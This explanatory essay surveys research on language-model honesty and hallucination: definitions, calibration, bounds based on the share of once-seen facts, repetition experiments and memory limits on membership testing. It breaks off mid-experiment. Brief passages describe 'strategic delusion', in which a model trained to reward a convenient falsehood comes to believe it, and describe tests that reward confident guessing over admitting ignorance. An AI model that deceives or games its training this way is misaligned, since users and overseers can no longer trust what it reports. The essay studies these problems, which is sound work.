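# Can a large language model be made fully honest, or only serve as an honest part of a larger system?

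## What a fully honest language model would be

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large collection of writing and uses them to continue the text a user gives it, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They get most well-known facts right, but they also invent book titles, court cases and dates in the same confident tone. In a strict sense, a fully honest model would assert only what its training data state or imply, and would otherwise say that it does not know. We call this corpus-bound honesty. Researchers disagree about whether a model can have this property by itself or whether it requires a larger system that looks up sources and checks claims.

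### How a model comes to produce a sentence

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the program processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers so as to predict each word from the words before it. (Strictly it predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) The result is a base model, which assigns a probability to any text at all. For a text of n words it multiplies the probabilities of the single words, each given the words before it:

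p̂(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Training pushes p̂ towards p, the distribution the training text came from. For each training text x, the penalty is −log p̂(x), which is large when the model gave x a low probability. The penalty does not depend on whether x is true. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, the training text has no labels that mark statements as true or false.

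Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or other programs rate highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to this stage and to extra computing power at the time of use.

When a user asks a question, the program computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A program that looked the answer up in a table would have returned the same date each time, or none. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many texts repeat the date that nearly all the probability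 falls on it. A developer can make the answers repeatable by setting the program to always pick the most probable token, but the date it gives for a person who hardly appears in the training text is still a guess.

### True, honest, supported, derivable

Suppose that Mia Holdner, whose name comes from the example sentences of Kalai and colleagues, was born on 1 April and that hardly anyone has written about her. When a model is asked for her birthday, its answer can meet or fail four standards.

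It may be true, which depends only on when she was born. It may be honest, which depends on what the model takes to be the case. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, wrote the difference in logical notation, where S is any statement:

- Truthful: for all S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for all S, if the system states S, then the system believes S.

The answer may also be supported, meaning that some training document states it, or derivable, meaning that it follows from what the documents state, even if none states it outright.

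| Training data on Mia Holdner | Model's answer | True | Honest | Supported | Derivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obituary giving 1 April | 1 April | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An obituary misprinting the date as 11 April | 11 April | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Her cousin's birthday, 31 March, and a remark that hers is the day after | 1 April | yes | yes | no | yes |
| No date for her | 1 April, by a lucky guess | yes | no | no | no |
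| No date for her, but 3 June for another Mia | 3 June, through a mix-up | no | yes | no | no |

The misprint is a problem for corpus-bound honesty because the model reproduces its source faithfully and still gives a wrong answer. Discussions of whether full honesty is possible therefore usually assume that the training data are true, since anything validly derived from true statements is also true. Even then, the data go out of date. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, gives the example of a model whose data end in September 2023. Asked after the Paris Games which Summer Olympics was the most recent, the model names Tokyo, which is wrong but agrees with all its training data.

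Honesty is hard to assess because someone has to determine what the model believes. Evans and colleagues suggest ascribing the beliefs that best predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. They doubt that inspectors could do this for an arbitrary system. And if training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood, a loophole they call "strategic delusion". For these reasons they would hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty, even though they think complete honesty may be achievable and complete truthfulness is not.

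Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, reply that "says only what it believes" is too thin a definition of honesty. They borrow a case in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. Mary answers that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true and she believes it, but she had a date with him the night before. On their account, an honest act gives the other person reason to trust the speaker, which rules out both Mary's answer and strategic delusion. The account also restricts honesty to things that it makes sense to treat as persons, so a mere tool can be reliable but not honest.

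Corpus-bound honesty avoids the problem of belief, because an inspector can compare the output with the documents without examining the model's inner state. On the stricter philosophical usage it is a form of reliability, but the engineering problem is the same under either name. It still allows Mary's trick, since a model could mislead using only supported sentences. "Imply" also needs a definition before anyone can check it.

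### Hallucination, coverage and soundness

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Researchers disagree about whether to define it by falsehood or by lack of support. OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, which would include the misprinted birthday. Bang and colleagues would exclude it, because they count only conflict with the training data or with the text that the user supplied. They accept support from any part of the data, so if it contained both 1 April and 11 April, neither date would count as a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces such differences to the choice of reference, since a summary is checked against the document it summarises and a general factual answer against the world.

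Theorists often choose the reference that is easiest to handle mathematically. *Innovation* (2026) explains that much of the theory rests on the framework of Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is anything that the source of the training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it generates a statement not in Wikipedia. Under that rule, the inference from the cousin's birthday would count as a hallucination, although it is sound reasoning from true premises.

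Abstention is an explicit refusal to give a definite answer, such as "I don't know". Coverage is the share or set of questions to which a system gives a definite answer. A system is sound if every definite answer it gives is correct. Soundness does not determine coverage, so the two must be measured separately.

Figures that OpenAI published for two of its 2025 models show why. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, but only about a quarter of the answers it gave were right, compared with nearly half for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which answered only about half the questions. Both models gave too many wrong answers to come near soundness.

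### Two things that calibration can mean

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often things turn out to be true or occur. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, calibration can refer to the text it generates or to the confidence it states, and the difference matters a great deal for honesty.

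A base model is calibrated in its generated text if it produces each sort of text about as often as that sort occurs in the distribution it learned from. In ordinary writing, the words "Mia Holdner was born on" lead to a date. A model that imitates such writing well will therefore produce a date even if her birthday wasn't in its training data, and because it spreads its probability over 365 dates, it will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and Vempala used this link between good imitation and error to derive a lower bound on hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a finished assistant, which should not hallucinate, ought to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

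The same model could state that any particular date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. That stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated and an excellent reason to abstain. Calibration of stated confidence, which would prevent false birthdays, is therefore a different property from the calibration that produces them, and a model can have one without the other. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that were told a coin lands heads with probability 0.7. The models repeat the figure correctly when asked, but the probabilities they use to generate their own heads and tails do not match it.

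*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models from four families on four sets of questions, counting differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer. In nearly every base model that answered directly, the probability of an answer was a good guide to how often such answers were correct. Post-training could destroy this relationship. A base model therefore contains usable information about when it is likely to be wrong, even though it doesn't normally use that information when generating text.

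### Two models that never assert a falsehood

Perfect honesty is easy to achieve in a program that doesn't have to be useful. The program could answer every question with "I don't know", or repeat a randomly chosen sentence verbatim from a stored collection of true training sentences. Kalai and colleagues mention both as models that make no errors, and Evans and colleagues had already noted that a system that states nothing satisfies their definitions of truthfulness and honesty.

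Neither program is any use for finding out when Mia Holdner was born. The first has no coverage. The second will probably respond with a true sentence about something else, and if its designer makes it choose the relevant sentence, it becomes a search engine. It still cannot work out her birthday from her cousin's, because no stored sentence contains that step. The two programs show that full honesty is possible, but not how much honesty a model can keep while answering a useful share of what people ask, including questions whose answers it must work out.

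### Can the model do it alone?

OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Knowing one's limits may be easier than knowing the answers. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to judge each case. On this view, tests cause much of the problem by scoring "I don't know" as badly as a wrong answer, which always makes guessing the better strategy. Developers can change that scoring.

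The opposing answer is that only machinery around the model can guarantee honesty. *A Speculative Neurosymbolic Blueprint for Truthful, Scientific, and Abstaining Machines* (2026), a personal blog essay, argues that training can nudge a program that samples likely text towards honest behaviour, but that the program cannot certify that it has complied because it has no dependable view of its own workings. The essay therefore proposes that the model should only suggest answers and that ordinary code should decide which ones to release. The code would be helped by retrieval (fetching documents when a question is asked, for the model to answer from) and by a verifier, a separate program, model or person that accepts or rejects the output before release. The essay concedes that firm guarantees cover only claims that a machine can check formally, which excludes most questions in ordinary language.

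The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns whether an honest model can exist and the other whether anyone could be sure of having one. A model might be honest even if no one could prove it. Evidence about current behaviour favours the doubters. Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA to four leading models of late 2025, under stated scoring rules equivalent to gaining one point for a right answer and losing three or nine for a wrong one. All four scored below zero, so a program that always outputs "I don't know" would have beaten them. This result covers only those four models and doesn't establish a limit on what training could achieve.

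The usual proof that a non-hallucinating model can exist also supports the first side less than it seems to. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to anything they can't answer. The program works, but it relies on exactly the kind of machinery that the other side wants to put around a model.

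Anyone who claims to have built an honest system should therefore be able to say what it guarantees (truth, agreement with certain documents, or something weaker), which part of the system provides that guarantee, and how many questions the system leaves unanswered to keep it. The database with a calculator guarantees correct sums and faithful copies of its entries. The database and the calculator provide the guarantee, and the system answers "I don't know" to almost everything that people want to know.

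## A model trained only on true statements

Training text contains falsehoods, and a model that imitates the text will repeat some of them. Removing them may be a first step towards an honest model, but a base model trained only on true sentences would still generate false ones. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often this happens for facts that follow no pattern. The limit depends mainly on how many of those facts appear exactly once in the training text.

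### Facts with no pattern

One of their examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because it had good reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well. If the same program writes whole sentences of this kind by itself, nearly all of them will be false, because only a tiny fraction of the possible lunches actually happened.

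Kalai and Vempala's proof concerns only what they call arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from the other facts in the training data, such as what someone ate for lunch or a person's birthday. A systematic fact, such as 572 < 120,523, follows from rules, and a model that has learned the rules can generate it correctly even if nobody has ever written it down.

It also assumes very favourable conditions. The world doesn't change, and each training document is drawn independently from the same source, contains at most one fact and has no errors. The model generates text without being asked any questions, so no misleading question can cause an error. Bad data can't explain errors that occur under these conditions.

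### Estimating what the data leave out

Training text of any length will lack some facts that its source could have supplied. Alan Turing found a way to estimate the size of this gap without counting the missing facts, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new.

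To see why, we can take one statement out of the sample and treat it as the next to arrive. It is new exactly when it appeared only once in the sample. If we do this with every statement in turn, the share that would have been new equals the share that appears once. If a fact has probability q of turning up in each draw, then after n draws its expected contribution is q(1 − q)ⁿ to the missing probability and q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ to the once-seen share. For rare facts the two are almost equal, and their totals over all facts differ by at most 1/n.

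A sample of 10,000 true birthday statements might mention Einstein many times but include 2,000 statements about people who appear only once. Dividing 2,000 by 10,000 gives an estimate that about 20% of further statements from the same source should concern people missing from the sample. In the supplement to their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues give the margin of error as 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N), where N is the sample size and γ is the risk that the true figure lies outside the margin. For 10,000 statements and a risk of 5%, the margin is about five percentage points either way.

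Suppose a model trained on the sample is calibrated in the text it generates. About 20% of the birthdays it generates will concern people missing from the sample, as in the source. The model has no information about these people's birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so about 19.95% of all the birthdays it generates will be false.

These false statements need not be about the 2,000 people who appear once. The model may have memorised all of their birthdays. Their number matters only because it indicates how many other people the sample missed.

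### The bound and why it holds

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability, whatever method the developer uses to train the model:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. To measure miscalibration, one groups statements to which the model gives the same or nearly the same probability, then compares the model's probabilities in each group with the average frequency of that group's statements in the source. Miscalibration is half the sum of the differences, so a perfectly calibrated model scores zero.

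Many plausible statements, both true and false, are absent from the training data. In the birthday example, the source produces statements from this set about 20% of the time. A model that gave them all a probability of zero would be badly calibrated, because some of them would keep appearing. A calibrated model must therefore draw about 20% of its output from the set. But true statements are rare in the set, and nothing in the training data distinguishes them from the false ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

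The previous section's program, which repeats random training sentences and makes no errors, is consistent with the bound because its miscalibration is large. It never produces a new statement, while its source does so 20% of the time, and that mismatch cancels the once-seen share in the bound.

The third term limits where the bound is useful. For lunches or book references, falsehoods outnumber facts so heavily that the term is close to zero. For birthdays, there are only 364 falsehoods for each fact, so the term is 300 ÷ 364, or about 0.82, which is more than the once-seen share of 0.2. The original bound therefore gives no guarantee for birthdays, although its reasoning still applies. A later theorem gives a better bound for birthdays.

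No general lower limit on how often calibrated models hallucinate can be much higher than the once-seen share. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorises its training facts and, with a probability equal to the once-seen share, generates a random unseen statement instead. The program would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than that share.

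### Turning the generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues later derived a broader bound by comparing two tasks. One is to generate valid text. The other is to look at a text and decide whether it is valid, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can do the second task, because it assigns a probability to every text and a user can treat high-probability texts as valid. They prove that if the model makes a poor classifier, it must also generate errors:

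err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | the set of valid texts |
| E | the set of plausible texts that contain an error |
| p | the distribution the training text comes from, which gives every error a probability of zero |
| p̂ | the model's own distribution |
| err | the probability that a text generated by the model is an error, p̂(E) |
| err_iiv | the share of wrong verdicts when the model serves as a classifier |
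| T | the texts that the classifier accepts |
| δ | the difference, ignoring its sign, between p̂(T) and p(T) |

|V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in V and E. Half of the classification test is valid texts from the training source, and the other half is errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise.

The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately. When the classifier accepts a false text, the model must have assigned it a probability above 1/|E|, but that text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

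The classifier's other mistakes are true texts that it rejects. Suppose these make up a share b of the training source, and so b/2 of the test. Rejected texts must then also make up a share of the model's output within δ of b. True texts can be only a small part of that share, at most |V|/|E|, because there are only |V| of them and the model gives each rejected text a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − |V|/|E| − δ of the model's output, is false.

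In the birthday example, about 20% of the test items concern people missing from the sample. The model has no information about their birthdays, so the classifier gets half of these items wrong on average. Rejecting every date wrongly rejects the true ones, accepting every date wrongly accepts the false ones, and mixing the two does no better. So err_iiv is about 10%, and doubling it gives the familiar 20%.

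For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem that holds with at least 99% probability. The error rate is at least the once-seen share, minus 2/(number of wrong answers per question), minus (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, minus δ. With 364 wrong dates, the second term lowers the bound by only half a percentage point, whereas the original bound guaranteed nothing. The third term is large in a small sample. For 10,000 statements it is about 0.9, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the 20% is only an expected rate. For 100 million statements with the same once-seen share, it falls to about 0.015, and the guaranteed error rate is about 18% minus δ.

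### Unsupported statements and admissions of ignorance

The bound is on the rate of false statements, whereas corpus-bound honesty also forbids true statements that the data neither contain nor imply. True data cannot support a false statement, as Kalai and colleagues pointed out in the 2025 version of their paper. When the data are true, a model's rate of unsupported statements is therefore at least as high as its rate of false ones, so the bound applies to both. For birthdays, the unsupported rate is slightly higher, because a lucky guess is unsupported too.

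The bound in the later theorem holds even if the training text includes examples of "I don't know" and such replies count as valid. From these examples, a base model learns how often writers admit ignorance, not when to admit its own. Suppose that people in the training text answer 70% of questions about birthdays and say they don't know in the other 30%. A calibrated model can reproduce those proportions for a person it has no information about, declining 30% of the time and inventing a date the other 70%.

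### Whether real base models are calibrated

Both bounds subtract the miscalibration δ, so they are informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect this after pretraining. Suppose the model gives the texts in T too little total probability. Multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would reduce the training penalty. If the model gives them too much, a number slightly below 1 would do the same. So as long as δ is above zero, a simple adjustment would still improve the model. The argument assumes the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, which seems safe for a large network.

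A small δ is a weak requirement, because a program that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero and produces almost nothing but errors. An inspector can estimate δ without knowing which texts are true, by comparing the share of training texts whose probability under the model exceeds the threshold with the same share of the model's own texts.

Tests of real models measure related kinds of calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* covered models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and found that base models were about equally well calibrated whatever their size. However, base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics questions. OpenAI's published plots for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and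 worse afterwards. As Kalai and Vempala point out, a multiple-choice test doesn't measure calibration in freely generated text, so this evidence is indirect.

### Experiments with controlled repetition

Nobody can list every true statement in a web-sized training set, or count how many appear only once. For *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) therefore built small artificial worlds in which they knew every true statement. A journal published the final version in February 2026.

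The first experiments used true facts about films from IMDb. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, the film, its director, its genre and its year. The researchers drew the number of copies of each fact at random from a Pareto distribution, so a few facts had very many copies and most had few. They then sampled 10,000 statements from this collection for training. By changing the shape of the distribution, they could change the share of facts that appeared only once while keeping every statement true.

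They then trained bigram models, very simple programs that choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model generated 10,000 new lists, and any list that wasn't a true film fact counted as a hallucination. As the once-seen share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%, roughly in a straight line.

A perfectly calibrated model should have come close to 100% at the top end. These models were not perfectly calibrated, and their miscalibration grew with the once-seen share, so a rate of 50% doesn't contradict the bound. Miao and Kearns did not test the inequality strictly. The exact coefficients they tried to fit varied with the model and the data, so they used the formula as a guide to the direction of the effect. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes the simulations as supporting the prediction,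 and they do support the direction of the effect, but their support for its size is weaker. A bigram model can also produce a falsehood by switching from one true list to another at an item they share, such as a director. This happens more because the model has a tiny memory than because facts are missing.

Miao and Kearns also made the bound easier to use on real data, where nobody knows the true distribution or can compute miscalibration. Their version replaces miscalibration with √(D/2), plus a correction for sample size. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the frequencies in the training sample and the model's probabilities. In the film experiments, D closely tracked the true miscalibration.

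### Reducing hallucination by spoiling calibration

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, as the formula suggests, making it less calibrated might help. Miao and Kearns tried this on the bigram models by counting a randomly chosen part of the training data twice. This didn't change the share of the original data that appeared only once. Doubling 312 of 5,000 examples, about 6%, halved hallucination in some cases. Doubling all of them had no effect because it left the proportions unchanged.

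For more realistic tests, they generated 10,000 fictional biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, field of study, job title and employer. They used four sentence templates to vary the wording. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, four older language models on these texts: T5-Small, T5-Large, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. The share of facts seen only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. As in the film experiments, the models hallucinated less when this share was lower.

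The best-documented success is with T5-Small, trained on data with a once-seen share of 27.65%. After two thirds of the training, Miao and Kearns began to repeat 5% of the examples ten times. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high. The model's error rate when asked to complete a particular fact, a measure of recall, stayed at about its earlier level, whereas ordinary training kept slowly lowering it.

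The effect depended heavily on the type of model. Late repetition helped both T5 models, which read the whole input with one component and write the output with another, but it made hallucination worse in both GPT-2 models. Repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models, but only by 8–10%, and did not change the final rate in the T5 models. Combining early and late repetition helped none of the four. GPT-2 is a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, so its smaller improvement is probably the better guide to what the method could do for a present-day chatbot, if it works in models that large at all.

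Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition moves probability towards facts the model has learned well, so that it less often generates text from the uncertain range where truths and plausible falsehoods are hard to tell apart. They preferred to repeat 15% of the examples five times late in training, and they recommend repetition contrary to the common practice of removing all duplicates from training data. They also warn that a model could bring up the repeated facts everywhere, much as an experimental version of Claude kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after Anthropic amplified one internal feature.

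The method reduces falsehoods by narrowing the model's output, without teaching the model to say when it lacks a fact. Taken to the extreme, it leads back to the program that repeats stored sentences.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound doesn't explain every invented fact. National capitals appear often in training text, so the share seen only once is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, in catalogues, on personal pages and in other people's references. The bound therefore doesn't explain why models invent references, which has been a notorious problem. Kalai and Vempala suspect the cause is a limit on how much a model can store. They note that a database of titles could help, even one built entirely from the model's training data.

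The bound also does not cover systematic errors, although the classification argument does. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so its input is "out of" whether the sentence began "She lost it and was completely" or "He lost it and was completely". If both beginnings are equally common and the model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time. No amount of true training text would change that, but a better model would. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found the single D.

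The simplest bound also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability in the source. People who eat the same lunch every day violate this assumption, because a model can learn their habits and guess correctly. Facts can also overlap, since anyone who had lunch at a restaurant on Tuesday has eaten there at some point. Kalai and Vempala give a version of the bound that allows milder irregularities, but its error term grows with them. According to *Innovation*, dropping the assumption about equal probabilities also multiplies the error term by the number of training documents, so the bound is informative only where the ratio of falsehoods to facts is far larger than that number. Kalai and Vempala add that models trained on real text, which has many facts in each document, might hallucinate less than their idealised setting implies.

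An honest model may still be possible, mainly because developers don't have to keep a model calibrated in this sense. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues say it is inevitable only for base models. Post-training can move probability from invented answers to "I don't know".

In the birthday example, an honest model would give the memorised date for everyone in its training sample and say "I don't know" about everyone else, so it would never state a falsehood. If users ask about people as often as the source mentions them, the model declines to answer about 20% of the time. Its source never declines, so the model's δ is about 0.2, and the bound then permits an error rate of zero. The model's coverage is about 80%, which the developer could have estimated before training by counting the people who appear only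 once in the sample.

Such a model is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't show how to build one. The model needs to recall 10,000 statements perfectly and reliably distinguish people who appear in its training data from people who don't. For the second task, Kalai and Vempala point to studies in which researchers detected many hallucinations from a model's internal activity, its probabilities or its answers to follow-up questions. Perfect recall is a separate problem, because a real network has to store its facts in a limited number of parameters.

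## Storing a closed list of facts in limited memory

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) studied the easiest version of this storage problem, in which a model has to remember a finite list of facts, all of them true and all seen in training. Missing facts are the source of error in the once-seen-fact bound, but they cause no errors here because the model is allowed to reject any statement that isn't on the list, even a true one. It is also allowed to reject listed facts it has forgotten. Yet if the model has too little memory for the list, it does best on a standard training objective by accepting some false statements with exactly the same confidence as the true ones.

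### Membership testing and the Bloom filter

Guo and Li treat the model as a membership tester, a program that stores a set of items and checks whether a candidate belongs to it. Here the items are facts, and the candidates are all plausible statements of the same sort, such as every pairing of a person with a date. A hallucination is a candidate that the tester accepts although it isn't in the set.

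In 1970, Burton Bloom devised the Bloom filter, a compact way to test whether an item belongs to a set. The filter is a row of bits, all initially 0. To add an item, the program runs it through several hash functions, fixed formulas that each turn any text into an apparently random position in the row. It then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test a candidate, it computes the candidate's positions the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the candidate was never added. If all of them are 1, the program accepts the candidate, although other items may have set those bits.

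A Bloom filter never rejects an item on its list, but it accepts some that aren't. It saves a lot of space because it doesn't store the items themselves. With about 9.6 bits per item, however long the items are, it wrongly accepts 1% of items that aren't on the list. Google Chrome once used a Bloom filter to screen web addresses against a list of malicious sites, and ran a full check only when the filter accepted an address.

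### The cost in bits

In 1978, Larry Carter and colleagues worked out the least memory that any such tester needs. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh's *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (2008) gives a version of their proof that counts memory states. Suppose a tester accepts every fact on its list and wrongly accepts a share ε of the other candidates. In any one memory state, the chance that it accepts all of n randomly chosen facts is about εⁿ. Handling every possible list therefore requires at least 1/εⁿ different states, and it takes n × log₂(1/ε) bits to distinguish that many.

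Each fact therefore takes at least log₂(1/ε) bits, which is 6.6 bits for a false-acceptance rate of 1% and 19.9 bits for a rate of one in a million. Bloom filters use about 44% more than this minimum, according to *ZOR filters* (2026), which describes a more compact design.

Guo and Li extended the result to testers that forget some facts or give graded confidence scores. Their theorem uses two distributions. One, μ_K, describes the scores that the tester gives to a randomly chosen fact, and the other, μ_N, describes the scores it gives to a randomly chosen non-fact. If the list is long and facts are very rare among the candidates, the memory required is about

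n × KL(μ_K‖μ_N) bits,

and a well-designed tester can manage with that amount. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, one takes each possible score, divides how often facts receive it by how often non-facts do, takes the base-2 logarithm, and averages the results over the facts. The cost is high when non-facts rarely receive the scores that facts receive, which is exactly what an honest model needs.

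For a tester that only accepts or rejects, forgets a share f of the facts and wrongly accepts a share ε of the non-facts, the formula becomes

bits per fact = (1 − f) × log₂((1 − f)/ε) + f × log₂(f/(1 − ε)).

With no forgetting, this is log₂(1/ε) again. Some forgetting makes the task cheaper:

| Facts forgotten | Bits per fact at 1% false acceptance | Bits per fact at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
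| None | 6.6 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| Half | 2.3 | 9.0 |

A model with a fixed amount of memory can therefore accept fewer falsehoods if it forgets more facts. At 6.6 bits per fact, forgetting 10% of the list lowers the false-acceptance rate from 1% to about 0.4%, and forgetting half lowers it to about one in 40,000. Guo and Li point out that this trade-off applies to any procedure that ends in a yes or no, including a long chain of checks on the model's own output. A check can do better only if it uses information about the facts that isn't already stored in the model.

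### A million false candidates for every fact

Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on the number of false candidates. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of someone who isn't on the list, and the program tries all 365 dates and answers with any date it accepts. At a false-acceptance rate of 1%, it would accept at least one date for about 97% of such people. At one in a million, it would do so for about 0.04%, which most users would probably think good enough.

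Book references have far more plausible false versions. Suppose the list contains 10,000 real references and there are a million plausible false ones for each, or 10 billion in all. A tester with an error rate of one in a million accepts about 10,000 false references along with the 10,000 real ones. A program that picked at random from the accepted references would be wrong about half the time. At an error rate of 1%, the accepted false references would outnumber the real ones by 10,000 to one. The same tester would do much better at checking references users had copied from a library catalogue, because nearly all of those are real.

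An honest model would ideally be a Bloom filter in reverse, which may forget facts but never accepts a falsehood. Guo and Li conclude that no such filter exists, because the memory needed to reject every non-fact grows without limit as the number of candidates grows, but it is finite for a fixed number. With a million false candidates per fact, storing the whole list exactly takes about log₂(10⁶ × e), or 21.4, bits per fact, only slightly more than the 19.9 bits needed for an error rate of one in a million.

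A tester with just 6.6 bits per fact could also be perfectly sound in this example. It could store a little under 30% of the list exactly and reject everything else, including the rest of the list. The share it can store shrinks as the number of candidates grows, because storing each fact exactly then takes more bits.

### Why training favours confident errors

A model that stored part of the list exactly and forgot the rest would score very badly under the usual training objective. Guo and Li consider a model that gives each candidate a confidence x between 0 and 1. The penalty is −ln x if the candidate is a fact and −ln(1 − x) if it isn't, so a forgotten fact with a confidence of 0 incurs an infinite penalty. To avoid this, the model would have to give a confidence above 0 to every candidate it can't classify, which would incur a penalty on nearly all the non-facts.

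They prove that only one pattern of scores makes the best use of limited memory. The model gives the same high confidence, x*, to every fact and to a share q* of the non-facts, and gives all other non-facts 0. The share depends only on the memory available, since each fact takes log₂(1/q*) bits to store. With 6.6 bits per fact, q* is 1%. A developer who penalizes errors on facts more heavily might raise x* from 0.9 to 0.99, but if the memory stays the same, 1% of non-facts will rise to 0.99 too.

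Answering only above a threshold score would not help such a model. Some non-facts have the same score as the facts, so any threshold that rejects those non-facts also rejects every fact.

The result depends on the penalty, though. A developer could instead set a fixed penalty for each fact the model forgets and a much larger one for each falsehood it accepts. The best model would then forget more and hallucinate less, within the limits in the table above.

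### Experiments with strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li first tested the prediction on very small networks. They drew 15,145 random strings of 15 letters to serve as facts, and trained two-layer transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) to tell these from other random strings. The networks had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters, about 0.6 to 2.2 per fact. Every training step included all the true strings and an equal number of new false ones, which is help that models don't get in ordinary pretraining.

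When the facts' scores clustered at high confidence, some non-facts scored in the same range, as the theorem predicts. When training penalized errors on facts only lightly, both sets of scores spread out, which the theorem doesn't predict. Guo and Li attribute this to the network's design. The networks stored close to 2 bits per parameter. The 15,145-parameter networks used about 12% more information than an optimal tester would need for the same error levels. In one run, a network stored 1.81 bits per fact. Even if it had used that memory perfectly, it would have given about 29% of non-facts the confidence of a fact.

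Raising the penalty for errors on facts improved recall, but it sharply increased hallucination and reduced how much information the networks stored about each fact. Guo and Li therefore advise developers to put more weight on rejecting falsehoods.

The theory assumes that facts are rare among the candidates, so they also shrank the pool of candidates. The excess over the optimum was 12–17% when facts made up 3% of the pool, but 40–45% when they made up 30%. (The appendix gives the share in the main runs as about 0.3%, which cannot be right for 15-letter strings, since there are more than 10²¹ of them. The prediction held at the higher shares as well, so little depends on this figure.)

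In a second set of experiments, Guo and Li used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, with 104,448 or 208,896 parameters. The adapter had to recognise 10,000 items, either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs (the numbers that identify books) from the Open Library catalogue. The false ISBNs had genuine four-digit beginnings and correct check digits, so they looked real.

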